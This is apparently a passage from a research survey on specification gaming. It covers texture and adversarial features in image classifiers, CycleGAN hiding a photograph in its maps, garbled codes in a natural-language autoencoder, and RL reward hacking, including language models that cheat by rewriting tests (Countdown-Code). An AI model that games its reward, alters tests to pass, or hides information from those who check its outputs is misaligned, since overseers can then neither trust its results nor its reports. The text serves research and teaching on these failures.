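Later work weakened the claim about texture. Hermann and colleagues (2020) found that the preference came mainly from the training objective and from how engineers cropped and altered the training images, and less from the network's design. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network does on new kinds of images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticised the cue-conflict test itself. The images that supplied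 the texture also carried colour and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more of it to work with. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have led them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

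| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A network that relied on texture alone should still classify images accurately after their pieces are shuffled, since each piece keeps its texture. But the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the finer grid. The test has weaknesses, some of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges that may themselves reduce accuracy. The team also chose most of the images from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

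The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a "bottle texture", so a network that recognised the outline of each small bottle would have counted as relying on texture. In the newer study, it would have counted as relying on local shape. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that different training data could reverse the preference for texture, which was already evidence against a fixed bias in CNNs. The claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture now looks doubtful, but both studies support the narrower conclusion that networks with older, simpler training used visual cues quite differently from people and that better training narrows the gap.

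Recognising objects by texture is a weak example of specification gaming, because a network that identifies elephants by their skin will usually be right about real photographs.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Some cues that classifiers use are too faint for people to notice. Researchers came across them through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The usual method resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's parameters, until the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The altered photograph may look the same as the original to a person.

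Many researchers had taken adversarial examples for a fault in the networks, caused for instance by chance patterns in a limited set of training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they arise at least partly from patterns that really do help to classify new photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

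E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

Here E stands for the average over the data. The feature is *robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label, on average, after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Here, a non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, meaning that it helps predict the label until an attacker makes small changes to the image. Suppose half of a set of photographs show dogs (labeled +1) and half show cats (labeled −1). A faint pattern makes certain pixels one step brighter in every dog photograph and one step darker in every cat photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255. If *y* is the label of photograph *x* and *f*(*x*) is the strength of the pattern, +1 or −1, then *y* · *f*(*x*) is always 1, and the pattern identifies the animal perfectly. But an attacker who can change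 each pixel by two steps can reverse the pattern, so that it always gives the wrong answer. The shape of the ears is harder to reverse because it involves much larger differences in brightness.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the normal training images.
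2. For each training image they chose a target class. In one version of the experiment the target was random. In the other it depended on the true class by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog might get the target "cat".
3. They altered each image very slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They gave the altered image the target class as its label. To a person, the new dataset looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
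5. They trained a new network on this dataset alone and tested it on normal, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly when the targets had been random and 43.7% when they had followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give about 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

If the alterations had been noise that happened to confuse the first classifier, the second network would have learned nothing from them about unaltered photographs. The fixed rule provides stronger evidence because it gave every picture that looked like a dog the label "cat", so a network that learned from what people can see would call normal dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint patterns in the altered images, and the same patterns must occur in normal photographs, where they correlate with the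 correct class. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns.

### Criticisms and replies

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. Gabriel Goh suspected that the alterations had also introduced faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a simple model that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the dataset with random targets, so such traces explain part of that result. It reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, on the dataset with the fixed rule, so the 43.7% reported for that dataset is the more reliable figure.

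*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offered a different explanation. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace concluded that a trained network's mistakes pass on what it has learned, even without the faint alterations. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this was close to their own explanation. A half-trained network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network can learn this useful association from the mistake.

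A third comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), helps decide between these explanations. Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. These examples fooled a newly trained network into giving the target class in only 0.8% of attempts, against 52.1% for the standard method. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly, against 23.7% in his own run with standard examples. Both datasets took their labels from the first network's predictions for the altered images, so learning from a network's mistakes can't by itself explain the difference. The standard alterations must contain something useful that Nakkiran's do not.

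His result also shows that some adversarial examples come only from faults in a particular network. He gave a second demonstration with images that were nearly all black or nearly all white, 10% of which had the wrong label. Although black and white are easy to tell apart, tiny changes to an image reversed the answers of a network that had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both points. They said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing the faults would not remove those.

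Researchers still debate what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. People can sometimes perceive the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of the images.

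### Whether an adversarial example is gaming

Adversarial examples are arguably a good example of specification gaming. The training objective rewards correct labels but doesn't specify which features the network should use, even if its designers wanted it to look at ears and tails. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, and the classifier uses whichever features lower its loss.

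They could have done so, and the effect of changing the objective supports this view. In adversarial training, the loss for each image is the largest loss an attacker could cause with a permitted change, so a feature that the attacker can reverse no longer helps. Changing the data can work too. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that did well on normal photographs and resisted attacks much better than usual.

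The opposing view is that an adversarial example shows a lack of robustness rather than specification gaming, because the attacker does the exploiting. Specification gaming requires a high score on the objective, and a network doesn't get one by labeling an altered photo of a dog as a cat. The altered photo was not in the training data, and if someone added it with the correct label, the network's answer would lower its score.

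The first side is describing how the network labels normal photographs, where the faint patterns help it score well. The second is describing its answer to an altered photograph, which is a mistake rather than gaming. Relying on the faint patterns is gaming if the designers wanted labels that stay the same when the picture looks the same, because the network scored well without doing that. If they only wanted correct labels for normal photographs, it isn't gaming, even though people don't use those patterns. Nakkiran's examples aren't gaming in either case, because they involve no useful pattern for the network to exploit. When the attacker is another model whose training rewards it for getting a high score from the first, that second model may be gaming its own objective.

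The watermark case doesn't depend on these distinctions. An ordinary picture of a horse without the watermark is enough to expose the fault, so nobody has to alter a photograph. The designers clearly wanted a classifier that recognises the animal. The watermark has nothing to do with horses and helped only because of how people had put the collection together, whereas the faint patterns still predict the right label on new photographs.

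The likely harms differ too. Like the snow detector, a classifier that relies on a tag can pass tests on pictures from the collection it was trained on and then fail for users whose pictures come from somewhere else. Relying on faint patterns matters most when someone has a reason to deceive the classifier, for example to get a banned picture past an automatic filter. Testers will not find that weakness by trying more normal photographs, however carefully they choose them, so they have to attack the classifier themselves.

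## An image translator that hid information in its own output

CycleGAN, a system that translates one kind of image into another, learns without the correct labels that came with every photograph in the pneumonia and horse datasets. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for tasks such as turning horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps. Later that year, other researchers found that its maps contained a signal, too faint for people to see, that a second network used to rebuild the original photograph.

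### Two networks and two kinds of loss

Engineers could train a translator by ordinary supervised learning if they had aerial photographs paired with the correct maps. For many tasks, such pairs are expensive or don't exist; for example, nobody photographed the scenes Monet painted. CycleGAN needs only a collection of photographs and a separate collection of maps, with no information about which photograph matches which map.

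One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map *F*(*x*). Another, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph *G*(*y*). Training adjusts both networks to reduce two kinds of loss.

The *adversarial loss* makes the output look real. Another network called a discriminator learns to tell real maps from the ones *F* produces, and *F* has a lower loss when the discriminator mistakes its maps for real ones. A second discriminator does the same for photographs. The adversarial loss doesn't ensure that a map shows the same place as the photograph, because *F* could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else.

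The *cycle-consistency loss* should rule that out. Translating a photograph into a map and back ought to return the original photograph, just as translating a sentence from English into French and back ought to return the original sentence. The loss is

L_cyc = E[‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖₁] + E[‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖₁].

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images, and E is again the average over the training images. The first term is therefore the average difference between a photograph and its reconstruction from the map. The second term is the same average for maps.

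When Zhu and colleagues showed people a real map next to one generated by the new method, people took the generated map for the real one in 23% of trials, against less than 3% for each of the earlier methods. The researchers also reported, without explaining it, that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even though an aerial photograph contains far more detail than a map.

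### Why a plain map scores worse

A street map doesn't show a roof's colour or what stands on it, so many different photographs share the same correct map. Suppose a spot on a roof is white in half of these photographs (brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255) and dark in the other half (brightness 40), while the map shows the same gray for both. *G* receives the same input either way, so it has to give the same output. Any value between 40 and 200 leaves an average error of 80.

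Now suppose *F* makes the gray one level darker whenever the spot is dark. The map looks the same to a person, but *G* can learn to paint a dark spot for the darker gray and a white one otherwise, which reduces the error to zero. On this loss, the map with the hidden signal scores better than the plain map, just as circling scored better than finishing in the boat race.

A 256 by 256 pixel colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one level, the map can carry about 39 kilobytes of hidden information, enough for a compressed photograph of the same size.

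Gradient descent can produce the code without trial and error. It calculates how a small change to each number in the map would affect the reconstruction, and adjusts *F* to make the changes that reduce the error. It also adjusts *G* at the same time, which makes *G* more responsive to those changes.

### The tests that revealed the signal

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid gray, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The researchers saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

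When the researchers increased the contrast in parts of the generated maps that looked empty, a fine pattern appeared. To find out whether *G* relied on it, they added noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Random noise of only three brightness levels changed the photographs almost as much as possible. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had much less effect. *G* therefore took most of its information from the fine pattern instead of the visible streets and buildings.

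In another test, the researchers edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* produced a photograph with both trees. But adding one of these changes to the map of a different photograph did not always produce a tree, and sometimes it only spoiled the picture.

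Chu and colleagues also encoded a photograph of their choice in an unrelated map by adjusting the map's pixels with gradient descent until *G* turned it into that photograph. This is the usual way to make an adversarial example. Changes too faint to see were enough for virtually any starting map. The necessary changes became smaller as CycleGAN trained, which suggests that *G* was learning to decode faint signals and didn't merely happen to be sensitive to them. This sensitivity is also a security risk, since anyone who can tamper with a map can choose the photograph that *G* produces.

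### Whether this was supervised learning

Dharna and colleagues say that such gaming is not limited to RL, and the only example they cite is this case, which they call "a supervised learning problem". They are right that gaming occurs outside RL, but their description of the case is loose. CycleGAN learns by gradient descent from a fixed collection of images, with no reward and no environment. But *F* was never given the correct map for each photograph, which supervised learning would require. Only the full round trip had a correct answer, which was the original photograph. Zhu and colleagues call the setting "unsupervised", with the quotation marks in their own text, and speak of supervision "at the level of sets".

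Unlike an ordinary classifier, CycleGAN also produces some of its own training data. *G* learns partly from maps that *F* has made, and the discriminators learn partly from a store of 50 images that the two networks generated earlier. The hidden code arose in these generated images, so nobody could have found it by looking through the original photographs and maps, as one could have found the snow behind the wolves. A careful designer might still have predicted it from the objective, because details that vanish from the map and then reappear must have been stored somewhere.

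The case fits the definition of specification gaming well. The networks achieved a low cycle-consistency loss, but the designers had hoped that the visible content of the map would carry the information. A perfect discriminator would detect the hidden pattern in areas where real maps are flat, and the adversarial loss would rise. The hidden signal helps only because the actual discriminator fails to detect it. The networks therefore exploited a weakness in a learned part of their objective as well as a flaw in the formula.

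### Freedom in the output

This kind of gaming doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It is better explained by an objective that only partly determined the output. A classifier trained on a photograph labelled "dog" can rely on any cue, but every answer except "dog" increases its loss. *F* can output any of countless maps that look real, and the objective doesn't specify which one is right.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) makes a similar comparison. It says that the problem does not occur in conditional GANs, whose discriminator also receives the correct label for each image and can compare real and generated examples of the same class. This is weaker support than it seems, because an ordinary conditional GAN has no second network that must rebuild the input, so it has no use for a hidden signal.

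Freedom in the output therefore matters only if the objective rewards the network for using it. In the roof example, suppose *F* also had the correct map for every photograph and received a penalty of one for each level of brightness by which it missed. The hidden signal would add half a point to this penalty on average and reduce the other loss by 80. If the two losses counted equally, *F* would still have a lower total loss with the signal, even though it now had a correct answer for every pixel. A classifier that outputs only the name of a category has no room for a signal like this.

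Gaming can also occur when the output is not free. The pneumonia and horse classifiers had a fixed answer for every image and still used cues that nobody intended. In RL, the output is usually free because a reward scores an action without specifying the correct one, and rare rewards constrain the output even less. Some of the risk that people associate with RL may therefore come from this freedom, which other kinds of training can share.

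### Later findings and remedies

Bashkirova and colleagues found hidden signals in all three image translators they tested. In one example from a driving game, CycleGAN was supposed to colour each object in a scene by category. It coloured a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. The cycle-consistency loss is meant to penalise such errors, but the hidden signal let CycleGAN avoid the penalty. Anyone who judged the translator by its reconstructions would have overestimated its accuracy.

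They also found signs of a hidden signal in a task that doesn't require one. The system translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another performing the same actions, so neither picture contained much information that the other lacked. The evidence is indirect, because it rests on the reconstruction's sensitivity to noise, but it suggests that a network may hide information even when it could achieve a low loss without doing so.

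The researchers tried two remedies. One adds random noise to the translated image before the second network receives it, which masks faint signals. The other adds a discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and tries to identify the reconstruction. To measure how much information remained hidden in the maps, they replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest colour on the map's normal palette and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. The table gives the results for aerial photographs and maps.

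| Training | Rise in error without the hidden signal | Accuracy of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.8 | 23.3% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 12.3 | 24.2% |
| CycleGAN with guessing | 7.5 | 24.1% |
| Supervised training on matched pairs | not measured | 30.1% |

Both remedies reduced the hidden signal considerably, but the maps became only slightly more accurate. This offers little support for Chu and colleagues' suggestion that a network unable to hide information might have to learn more meaningful translations. Matched pairs helped far more, presumably because each pair includes the correct map.

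Other researchers filter the signal out. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) does this with microscope images of cell nuclei, removing the finest detail from each generated image much as JPEG compression does. The filter also removes real detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei, but the researchers argue that their task doesn't need it.

Another approach is to store the missing information openly. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, so that *F* could store whatever the map doesn't show there. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) uses a related design that attaches extra variables to each image. This approach reduces the incentive to hide information, and it accounts for the fact that a map alone can't determine a photograph.

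### The same round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a similar system whose intermediate output is text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They wanted to make a language model's activations readable. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. One network turns an activation into a short English description, and a second network turns the description back into an activation. The loss is the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The researchers point out that nothing in this loss requires the description to be readable or related to the activation's content.

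In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved, so the first network was passing on information in a form people could not read. Unlike *F*, this network learned by RL, with reconstruction accuracy as its reward. CycleGAN had reached a similar result without RL, which suggests that the round-trip objective matters more here than the type of training. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

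Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with the garbling by training both networks on readable summaries and then penalising the first network for drifting from that style. They have not seen hidden codes in their runs since, but they think enough further training would probably produce them.

Readable text could still hide information, as CycleGAN's ordinary-looking maps did. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. The Anthropic team did find descriptions with false details, including one that named a particular king when the text had mentioned only the dynasty.

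The team also found evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words matters. The language model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and this appeared in the description of its activation. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the second network to turn the edit into a change to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half of the time, which would not have happened if the description were purely a secret code unrelated to what the words mean.

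## Reinforcement-learning agents that score points without doing the task

CycleGAN's training procedure could calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the loss. In RL, the environment usually returns only a reward for what the agent did, so training can't reinforce a behaviour until the agent has tried it. This is how a racing boat learned to circle in a lagoon, and how a robot arm learned to turn over a brick it was supposed to stack.

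### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers included it in a set of games for testing how well RL systems play racing games, and used the game's own score as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

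The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. This was more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

If the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each, a boat that finishes the race can earn 3,000 points, while a boat that circles past three reappearing targets exceeds that total on its eleventh lap. Awarding points for targets would have been harmless if the targets had not reappeared. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon, and they conclude that designers have to examine the reward and the environment together.

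Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for steps towards a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best, unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward adds points when some measure of progress rises and subtracts as many when it falls by the same amount. If the boat gained a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would earn nothing (ignoring any discount on later rewards). But OpenAI's researchers used the score that came with the game, which was standard practice, and had not designed the points as a shaping reward.

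The same flaw occurred in a set of battles based on the game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields, but some enemy units had shields that regenerate. Instead of destroying these units, the agents repeatedly shot down the shields and let them recover.

### The brick that the arm turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and put it on top of another within 7.5 seconds. At first they gave a reward of 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the arm learned nothing. They then added rewards for intermediate steps.

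| Step | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is close to the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The most detailed version also had rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the brick and as the brick approached its destination.

The condition for grasping assumes, as the researchers' table states, that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. In one version, however, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the full height of the brick, so the arm could earn the grasping reward without holding anything.

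Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in a single clause, together with two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking would have meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. The researchers eventually got the arm to do the task, and a trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

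### How trial and error finds an exploit

An untrained agent behaves more or less at random, so on one of its many attempts the boat might drift into the lagoon and hit a target or two without anyone showing it the way. Training then makes the movements that led there more likely, so the agent visits the lagoon more often and has more chances to stay for a second round of targets. Staying earns more points, so training reinforces that too. Small accidental improvements can add up to a well-timed circle without anyone planning it.

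Popov and colleagues say that RL is more complicated than supervised learning partly because of this same feedback between a policy and its data. Their robot arm explored by adding random noise to each movement. A second network learned to estimate how much reward each movement would eventually bring, and training shifted the policy towards movements with higher estimates.

A simpler method, the basic policy gradient, is easier to compare with supervised learning. Let π_θ(*a* | *x*) be the probability that a model with parameters θ responds to the input *x* with *a*, which may be a label or an action. For each example, the two methods change the parameters in these directions:

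- Supervised learning: ∇_θ log π_θ(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the label in the dataset.
- Policy gradient: *R*(*x*, *a*) · ∇_θ log π_θ(*a* | *x*), where the model itself has sampled *a*, and *R* is the reward for it.

Here ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of a response. Supervised learning raises the log-probability of the given label, while the policy gradient raises the log-probability of the action the model sampled, in proportion to the reward. If the sampled action is the labelled one and its reward is 1, the two expressions are identical.

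The policy gradient and the supervised gradient still differ on average. Suppose the labelled answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. The policy gradient then changes the model only when the model samples the labelled answer, so its average is π_θ(*y* | *x*) times the supervised gradient. If the model gives that answer once in 1,000 tries, RL starts out learning at a thousandth of the speed of supervised learning. But both push the model towards the same answers, so sampling alone doesn't create an exploit. An exploit also requires the reward to be higher for something the designer did not want.

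### A route that pays 10 and an exploit that pays 100

Suppose an agent chooses between an intended route that gives a reward of 10 and an exploit that gives one of 100. Let *p* be the probability that it chooses the exploit, and suppose *p* starts at 1 in 1,000. The model has one parameter, the log-odds log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The gradient of log *p* with respect to this parameter is 1 − *p*, and the gradient of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*.

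The agent tries the exploit with probability *p* and the intended route with probability 1 − *p*, so the average policy gradient is

*p* · 100 · (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) · 10 · (−*p*) = 90 *p*(1 − *p*).

This is positive for any *p* between 0 and 1, so the exploit keeps becoming more likely even though the intended route also earns a reward. With a step size of 0.01, one try of the exploit raises its log-odds by about 1, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. One try of the intended route lowers the log-odds by only 0.0001, so the other 999 tries undo only about a tenth of the exploit's effect.

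Supervised training on demonstrations works differently. If a share *q* of the demonstrations use the exploit, the average gradient is

*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

The rewards don't appear in this expression. Training moves the probability of the exploit towards the fraction of demonstrations that use it, so if all of them show the intended route, the exploit becomes rarer. The table shows both kinds of training with the same step size and the average gradient for every update.

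| Updates | Exploit under the policy gradient | Exploit under supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1 in 1,005 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 1,010 |
| 1,100 | 5% | 1 in 1,011 |
| 1,150 | 94% | 1 in 1,012 |
| 1,250 | 99% | 1 in 1,012 |

Supervised training has little effect because the model already takes the intended route 99.9% of the time. With policy-gradient training, someone who checked a few dozen attempts after 1,000 updates would probably see nothing wrong, but 150 updates later the agent would hardly ever take the intended route.

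Because training uses limited samples, whether an agent finds an exploit also depends on chance. An exploit with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring on each try has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 tries, and a policy that gives it zero probability will never find it. This also explains why OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as a remedy for the boat-racing agent. Nearly all people try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would too.

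*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and were rewarded if a test accepted the answer, but they could cheat by rewriting the puzzle or the test. Of eight models trained directly by RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. These models hardly ever cheated when RL began, but several soon cheated regularly, and one eventually did so in 96% of its answers. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, still did not cheat. The supervised stage had made cheating slightly more likely, and RL made it dominant in some models.

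In that experiment, cheating earned no more reward than a correct solution, so it helped only on puzzles that the model would otherwise have failed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this directly with two small language models by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began cheating. The incentive to use an exploit depends on how much reward it brings compared with the agent's realistic alternatives, as in the calculation above.

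### Hackable proxies

A designer might hope to avoid all this by finding a simplified reward that is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward used in training. Let *J*_true(π) and *J*_proxy(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns. The pair of rewards is *hackable* for a given set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

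*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′).

In other words, moving from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. Any list that scores higher on this proxy includes at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for the loss if it leaves out the kitchen.

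A proxy that is safe when the robot can only follow fixed lists can become hackable if the robot may also act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 in true reward and 0 from the proxy. A robot that tosses a coin, then cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, earns 0.5 from each on average. The coin-tossing robot ranks higher under the proxy, although it does less of what the owner wants.

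Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of a true reward and a proxy is hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Their argument is simplest for policies that may choose at random, once at the start, between the best and the worst available behaviour. Changing the odds of this choice can produce a mixture with any average reward between the two extremes. For any other policy, there is therefore a mixture that equals it in true reward and a mixture that equals it on the proxy. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two mixtures are the same for every policy, which means that the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The researchers extend the result to policies whose choices depend only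 on the current situation. For these policies, the only safe simplification of the true reward is one that gives every policy the same value.

If the policies are restricted to a finite set that don't all behave alike, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. The designer's own proxy may still be unsafe, as the robot that was rewarded only for the attic shows. It isn't enough to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain a continuous range of policies, and the proof applies to them.

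Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition includes even tiny losses of true reward and pairs of policies that training may never reach. It also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a pair of rewards is hackable if some policy does very well on the true reward in ways the proxy doesn't measure. One of their examples is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

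The result can't show that RL is riskier than supervised learning either, because it concerns which policies exist, not how training finds them. A classifier can be treated as a policy that takes one action per image and earns a reward of 1 for a correct label. Accuracy at one hospital and accuracy at another are then two rewards, and some classifiers will do better on the first and worse on the second. RL matters because its search can lead from one such policy to another.

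### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to measure how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on the flawed rewards, then scored them with the true rewards. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

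With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse by the true measure. In four of these cases the decline was abrupt, which the researchers call a *phase transition*. In the clearest example, the agent controlled some of the cars trying to join a motorway from a slip road. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge the cars smoothly. Networks above a certain size stopped the joining cars altogether. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

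This example was the only case reported in which the flawed reward and the true one were negatively correlated. In most of the others, the two rose and fell together across an agent's attempts, yet pursuing the flawed reward could still lower the true one. A high correlation among ordinary attempts therefore doesn't make a reward safe to maximise.

The count of five depends on what "more capable" means. One of the Atari rewards seemed harmless when the researchers enlarged the network, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true score rose and then fell. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared each agent with a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

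These were small networks trained from scratch, and their results don't establish a general trend. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern in coding agents. It gave models visible tests to pass and then checked their programs with hidden ones. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests. Scores fell less on the hidden tests for stronger models, but fell even for the strongest. Pan and colleagues varied network size under one flawed reward, while *SpecBench* compared finished models that also differed in training. A more capable agent is better at finding exploits but also at doing the real task, and the second advantage may outweigh the first.

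### What the two cases have in common

The designers wanted a finished race and a stacked brick, and they visibly got neither. The boat scored higher than any boat that completed the course normally. The arm is a less clear case. Popov and colleagues don't give the rewards for the faulty version, but if they matched the published ones, stacking would have paid four times as much as the flip. The arm would then have learned to collect an easy reward before finding a larger one. This is still gaming of the grasping reward, but a better search might have fixed it. In the boat race, a better search would only have found a faster way to circle.

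Both flaws existed before training. The game's rules made the targets reappear, and the researchers' code used the wrong point on the brick. A careful reader of the rules or the code could have noticed the problem, but the trials revealed how to exploit it. Reading the rules alone would not show that hitting three particular targets in a lagoon would score more than finishing the race.

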